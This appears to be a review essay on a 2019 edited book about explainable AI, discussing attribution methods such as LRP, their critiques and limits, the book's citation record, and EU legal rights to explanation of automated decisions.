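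Individual heatmaps had already exposed the copyright mark. SpRAy produced a more impressive result by finding a pattern that people had missed when they went through the heatmaps of all 20 classes. The deep network identified some aeroplanes by the padding added to make their photographs square, which usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

Explanations revealed an artefact in the video model discussed in Chapter 16. The chapter's preprint, *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2018), explained 1,000 predictions of a network that had learned 487 sports from about a million YouTube videos. The network saw only 16 frames at a time. Deep Taylor decomposition gave the first and last frames more relevance than the middle ones, as if the network needed information from outside the clip. An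 untrained copy showed the opposite pattern, so training had produced the effect. Anders and colleagues then used every second frame, so that each clip covered more time. The effect shrank, and the share of videos with the right sport among the top five guesses rose about 1 percentage point above the 60% baseline, without retraining. This small gain was the best result from ten frame spacings.

They also measured whether relevance rose towards the end of a clip. It rose slightly with deep Taylor decomposition but fell slightly with the squared gradient. The border effect appeared with both methods, which makes it the safer finding.

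### Comparisons with known science

Several chapters use explanations to learn about the world, or at least to check that a model is consistent with existing scientific knowledge. Chapter 15 covers the pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes for self-driving cars. Chapter 18, *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery*, interprets networks that predict the properties of molecules. Chapter 21 reviews neural decoding, which uses recordings of brain activity to infer what people perceive or do.

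In chapter 17 the explanation is part of the model. In the chapter's preprint, *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks*, Schütt, Gastegger and colleagues (2018) used networks that predict a molecule's energy by adding up a contribution from each atom. After training on 100,000 small molecules, their network SchNet had an average error of 0.35 kcal/mol, compared with 0.77 for an older design, the Behler-Parrinello network. They then used the atoms' contributions to rank rings of six carbon atoms by stability. SchNet favoured rings next to groups that extend the ring's shared electrons, while the older network favoured groups that donate electrons to the ring. Chemists know both effects, so both rankings look plausible even though they differ. There is no unique physical way to divide a molecule's energy among its atoms, so agreement with textbook chemistry is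 a lenient test.

A second comparison is harder to dismiss. Schütt and colleagues trained SchNet on crystals containing 89 elements, and the network learned a list of numbers for each element. When they compared these lists, elements from the same group of the periodic table tended to lie close together, and in some groups they were roughly in order from light to heavy. The network had started from random values, so it must have learned these similarities from the crystals. However, the two-dimensional plot that shows this captures only about 20% of the variation in the numbers.

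*NeuralHydrology* (Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of chapter 19, explains LSTMs that predict a river's flow from the previous 365 days of weather. The researchers trained one for a snowy river basin and one for a basin without snow, each on 15 years of data. On later years they scored 0.76 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The researchers then used integrated gradients to measure how far back the weather still affected the prediction. In the snowy basin this was less than 10 to 20 days in summer but 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, reaching back to the first snow of winter. The exact figures depend on a threshold that the researchers chose by trial.

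One memory cell in the snowy basin's network behaved like a store of snow, filling in freezing weather and emptying as temperatures rose. Kratzert and colleagues had no snow measurements, so they identified the cell by comparing it with an established hydrological model's output. The memory cells tracked groundwater more closely in the basin without snow, even though groundwater supplies less of the flow there (44% against 66%), and the researchers could not explain why.

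### Inputs that help without being evidence

Chapter 20, by Douglas and Anderson, gives a reason to be careful with all such interpretations. Brain researchers often fit a linear model that predicts, for example, what a person is seeing from activity in many parts of the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn that when the measurements, or the noise in them, are correlated, a region with a large weight may carry no information about the image.

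*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that explanation methods can give the higher score to an input that carries no information about the target. Suppose a model should predict y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is noise unrelated to y and x₁ = y − x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which cancels the noise and recovers y exactly. If y is 1 and the noise is 4, then x₁ is −3. Gradient times input, LRP-0 and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all give x₁ a score of −3 and x₂ a score of 4. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. A person's age can be a suppressor variable in a medical model, because it may be unrelated to a disease but still help to show whether a blood pressure reading is unusual.

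Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP (the approach behind KernelSHAP) among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. The removal test does not detect this problem, because deleting x₂ makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues regard axioms such as sensitivity as useful sanity checks that do not establish whether an explanation is correct.

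A defender can answer that the scores are right about the model, which does use x₂. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes between judging an explanation by the features responsible for the true label and judging it by the features that influence the prediction. It adopts the second standard, as it notes most evaluations do, and by that standard the score of 4 is not an error.

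The criticism therefore matters most where researchers draw conclusions about the world. In the data for chapter 19, sunlight and temperature rise and fall together over the year, so the negative score for sunlight in the snow cell could mean that sunshine shrinks the snow, as Kratzert and colleagues suggest, or that the network uses one input to correct another. The copyright mark is a clearer case because it occurred mainly on horse photographs, and pasting it onto a car made the classifier answer "horse".

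No one knows how often suppressors distort real explanations. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulated data, but wrote that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the book's editors, co-wrote the paper. Methods that also use the training data can do better. Haufe and colleagues report that the Pattern approach, which is related to PatternAttribution, rejects the suppressor in their linear examples, and that newer versions for non-linear models have done well in benchmarks.

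### Randomised networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They reasoned that if a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network has learned. Several methods did badly, and later work suggested discarding them.

LRP also scores poorly on this check. Its developers, including Montavon, Müller and Samek, responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They give two reasons why the two tests give different results.

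The first reason is that the check favours noisy explanations, such as gradients. It measures how similar two heatmaps are, and two unrelated random patterns score as almost completely different, though neither explains anything. The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet, connections that skip layers preserve even more, and the two sets of outputs remained clearly correlated.

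Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned, but they argue convincingly against using the check for this to rank methods. Their evidence that LRP is better is less convincing, because it comes from a covering test with the limits described by Samek and Müller and by Haufe and colleagues.

### Impossibility results and the newest tests

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

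The problem arises even with a single feature, x, whose baseline is 0 and whose input value is 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another function rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1. A complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, because the score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input. Yet a small increase in x would raise the first output and lower the second, so the score doesn't show which way to change the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for such questions these methods can do no better than random guessing when the possible models are varied enough.

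Gradient times input is not complete, and its scores of 1 and −2 distinguish the two functions. LRP-γ is also outside the theorem's scope because its scores depend on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. This does not prove that LRP-γ answers the question any better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that scoring groups of features instead of single ones can avoid the problem.

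Explanation methods often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey traces such differences to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline in integrated gradients and the conservation rule in LRP.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one known edit to test whether attribution methods could pick out the affected features of a sparse autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP and integrated gradients both scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.51 to 0.52 when it removed something. The benchmark is imperfect, since the model's output moved in the expected direction for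 only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals.

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the link between an explanation's correctness and its helpfulness as largely untested. In earlier user studies, some kinds of explanation helped people predict what a model would do, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions. Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which people given explanations tended to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

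## How has the book been used, and is it a reference text for European research?

José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in July 2020. He called it "a very valuable collection" for people who apply deep learning and want to know the key current explanation techniques, and thought it would give newcomers a glimpse of where research was heading. These remarks come from the publisher's publicity, which would leave out any reservations he had.

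### Counting readers and citations

Crossref, where publishers register their publications and reference lists, counted 396 citations of chapter 1 in April 2026. For chapter 10, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), Springer's website showed 267 citations and about 35,000 accesses in November 2025 or earlier. The two citation counts can't be compared closely because they come from different dates and perhaps different databases.

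Citation counts differ between databases because each searches different material. Crossref uses the reference lists that publishers supply, while Google Scholar also searches preprints and theses and usually finds more. Edited books are also harder to count because some authors cite a single chapter and others cite the whole volume. Altmetric, a service that tracks attention to research, shows the same 728 citations for chapter 11, by Arras and colleagues, and for chapter 20, *Feature Fallacy* (Douglas and Anderson, 2019). Two chapters on such different subjects are very unlikely to have exactly the same total, so the number probably counts citations of the whole book rather than of either chapter.

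In May 2022 Samek's institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2022), reported over 300,000 downloads of the book worldwide but did not specify whether it counted whole books or chapters. Springer sells the chapters separately, and if the figure counts chapters, the average is about 13,600 downloads for each of the 22 chapters.

Altmetric also shows how many users of Mendeley, a program for managing references, have saved a chapter. In autumn 2024 the figure was 418 for chapter 10 and 138 for chapter 11. Undated figures for four other chapters are lower:

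- 102 for the chapter on quantum chemistry by Schütt and colleagues
- 39 for Alber's *Software and Application Patterns for Explanation Methods* (2019)
- 32 for Fong and Vedaldi's *Explanations for Attributing Deep Neural Network Predictions* (2019)
- 15 for *Feature Fallacy*

Chapter 10, by Montavon and colleagues, had more readers than the other five together. Mendeley listed an occupation for 259 of the people who had saved it, and 188 of them were students, which fits a chapter written as a tutorial.

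### Was it the first edited book on explainable AI?

Fraunhofer HHI (2019) announced the book as "the first edited book about XAI". This is wrong unless one counts only books with "explainable AI" in the title. Springer had already published *Explainable and Interpretable Models in Computer Vision and Machine Learning* (2018), edited by Escalante, Escalera and colleagues, which also collects research on explaining machine learning.

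Montavon, Hansen and Müller, editors of the 2019 book, had co-written a chapter in the earlier volume, on how to structure neural networks so that their predictions are easier to explain. Chapter 10 of the 2019 book cites that chapter and one other in that volume.

### The successor volume and other European uses

The book has a direct successor, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), which also grew out of a workshop, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. Samek and Müller were the only editors to return. They were joined by Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Taesep Moon and Ruth Fong, who had co-written chapter 8 of the first book.

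*xxAI* takes up several tasks that the first book left open. In chapter 1 of that book, Samek and Müller suggested that developers could use explanations to improve a model or make it smaller, and left certification and legal uses to future work. According to Fraunhofer HHI, several chapters of *xxAI* describe how to use explanations to improve models, and others discuss fairness, causality and the law. One chapter extends methods built for classifiers to unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and generative models. The new book is free to read, whereas Springer has charged about $30 for a single chapter of the first book and $80 for the e-book.

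Software developers in Europe have also used the 2019 book. The bibliography of Zennit, a Berlin library for computing LRP and similar explanations, includes chapter 10. Sebastian Lapuschkin, a co-author of that chapter, co-edited the proceedings of the 2024 World Conference on Explainable AI in Malta, but this does not show that the conference's other participants rely on the book. *xxAI* and Zennit also come from the circle of researchers who wrote the book, so they are better evidence of a continuing research programme in Berlin than of wider adoption in Europe.

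### Is "reference text" the right label?

A field's reference text should be useful to researchers on many topics, including researchers with no connection to its authors. Chapter 10 comes close to being a reference text for LRP. It collects the rules, their mathematical justification and practical advice in 17 pages, and readers save it far more often than the other chapters for which figures are available. Chapter 1 is convenient to cite when making the general case for explainable AI. The small numbers for chapters 8, 20 and 22 suggest that many people who know one of the popular chapters never use the rest of the book.

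Two other works have a better claim to be the reference text for the field as a whole. In 2020 Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, many of them in Spain, published a long survey that defines explainable machine learning by the audience it serves. It classifies methods for machine-learning models in general and, separately, for deep learning. Christoph Molnar, a statistician who trained in Munich, wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a free online textbook that he has revised several times. Each work has thousands of citations, many more than any single chapter of the Springer volume.

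A survey gives authors one source to cite for definitions, and a textbook explains every method in the same notation. The 22 chapters of the Springer book have different authors, who don't always use terms in the same way, and the book came out before most work on explaining transformers. Its advantage is detail, since its authors often describe their own methods or experiments.

It is harder to test whether the book is a reference text for European research in particular. Mendeley lists the country of all 418 readers of chapter 10 as unknown, and the citation totals do not separate European papers from others. Many of the book's authors worked in Europe, but so did many of the people who wrote the rival survey and textbook. The book is better described as an influential European collection and a standard source on LRP than as the reference text for European research.

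### A right to explanation in EU law?

In chapter 1 of the book, Samek and Müller write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) added a right to explanation in Articles 13, 14 and 22. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant would in principle have a right to know why and could check whether the decision broke anti-discrimination law. They acknowledge that it was not yet clear how the rules would work in practice, but they do not mention that legal scholars disagreed about whether the right existed.

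The disagreement came from the GDPR's wording. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations that make fully automated decisions about people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lists safeguards for people affected by such decisions, including the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people a right only to general information about how a system works, not to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

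The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her the score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but claimed it could withhold the rest as trade secrets. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. The customer still received nothing more, so she went back to court to have the decision enforced.

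In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm does not have to hand over its algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). If it believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

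The Court based this right on Article 15, which lets people ask an organisation how it uses their data and contains the same phrase about "meaningful information". Samek and Müller do not cite Article 15. They were right that EU law contains a right to explanation, but they presented it as settled about five and a half years before the Court confirmed it.

The EU's AI Act has since added another such right. Article 86, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services, according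 to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to fully automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with an AI system's help.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general application date, and Article 86 has no separate date. An amendment of July 2026, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 therefore formally applies, but it probably has little practical effect until then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

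### Would the book's explanations satisfy the law?

In the Austrian case, the main obstacle was secrecy, which the book's methods don't address. They help when a company can't explain its own model, not when it refuses to. The Vienna court's appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the personal data it had used, such as the customer's date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. If the formula is a weighted sum, those values show exactly what each factor contributed, without LRP.

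They are more useful when the model is a neural network. Suppose a lender's network computes max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 3. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 2 and is refused. LRP-0 assigns 3 to income and −1 to debt, so she learns which data the network used and that the debt counted against her. But these scores do not include the lender's threshold, so she can't tell that paying off the debt would have been enough.

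The Court suggested that this second kind of explanation, of how far a change in a person's data would have led to a different result, could be sufficient. Attribution methods are not designed to provide it. In this small example she could work out the answer once she knew the threshold, but in a deep network the scores may not even show in which direction to change an input, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients and SHAP. Erasure methods like the one in chapter 8 come closer because they change the input and measure the effect on the output. For a loan, the lender would also have to choose realistic changes, such as paying off a debt rather than erasing the applicant's age.

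The Court's words "actually applied" also bear on the dispute about suppressor variables. The firm has to explain what it did with a person's data, so a high score for an input the model uses is correct, even if that input alone has nothing to do with repaying loans. The applicant could still misread the score as evidence that, for example, people of her age are bad borrowers. A lender would need to explain in plain language that the model can use an input that doesn't predict repayment by itself, and a list of scores doesn't explain that.

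Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the whole procedure, which no attribution method can supply. An attribution doesn't show whether an employee reviewed the network's output or could have overruled it, because those are facts about the organisation. It could still help to explain the main elements of the decision, but the lender would have to choose a method and a baseline. That choice can change the scores for the same refusal, and a company that wants to keep applicants calm, the kind Weller warns about in chapter 2, could pick the version that invites the fewest complaints.
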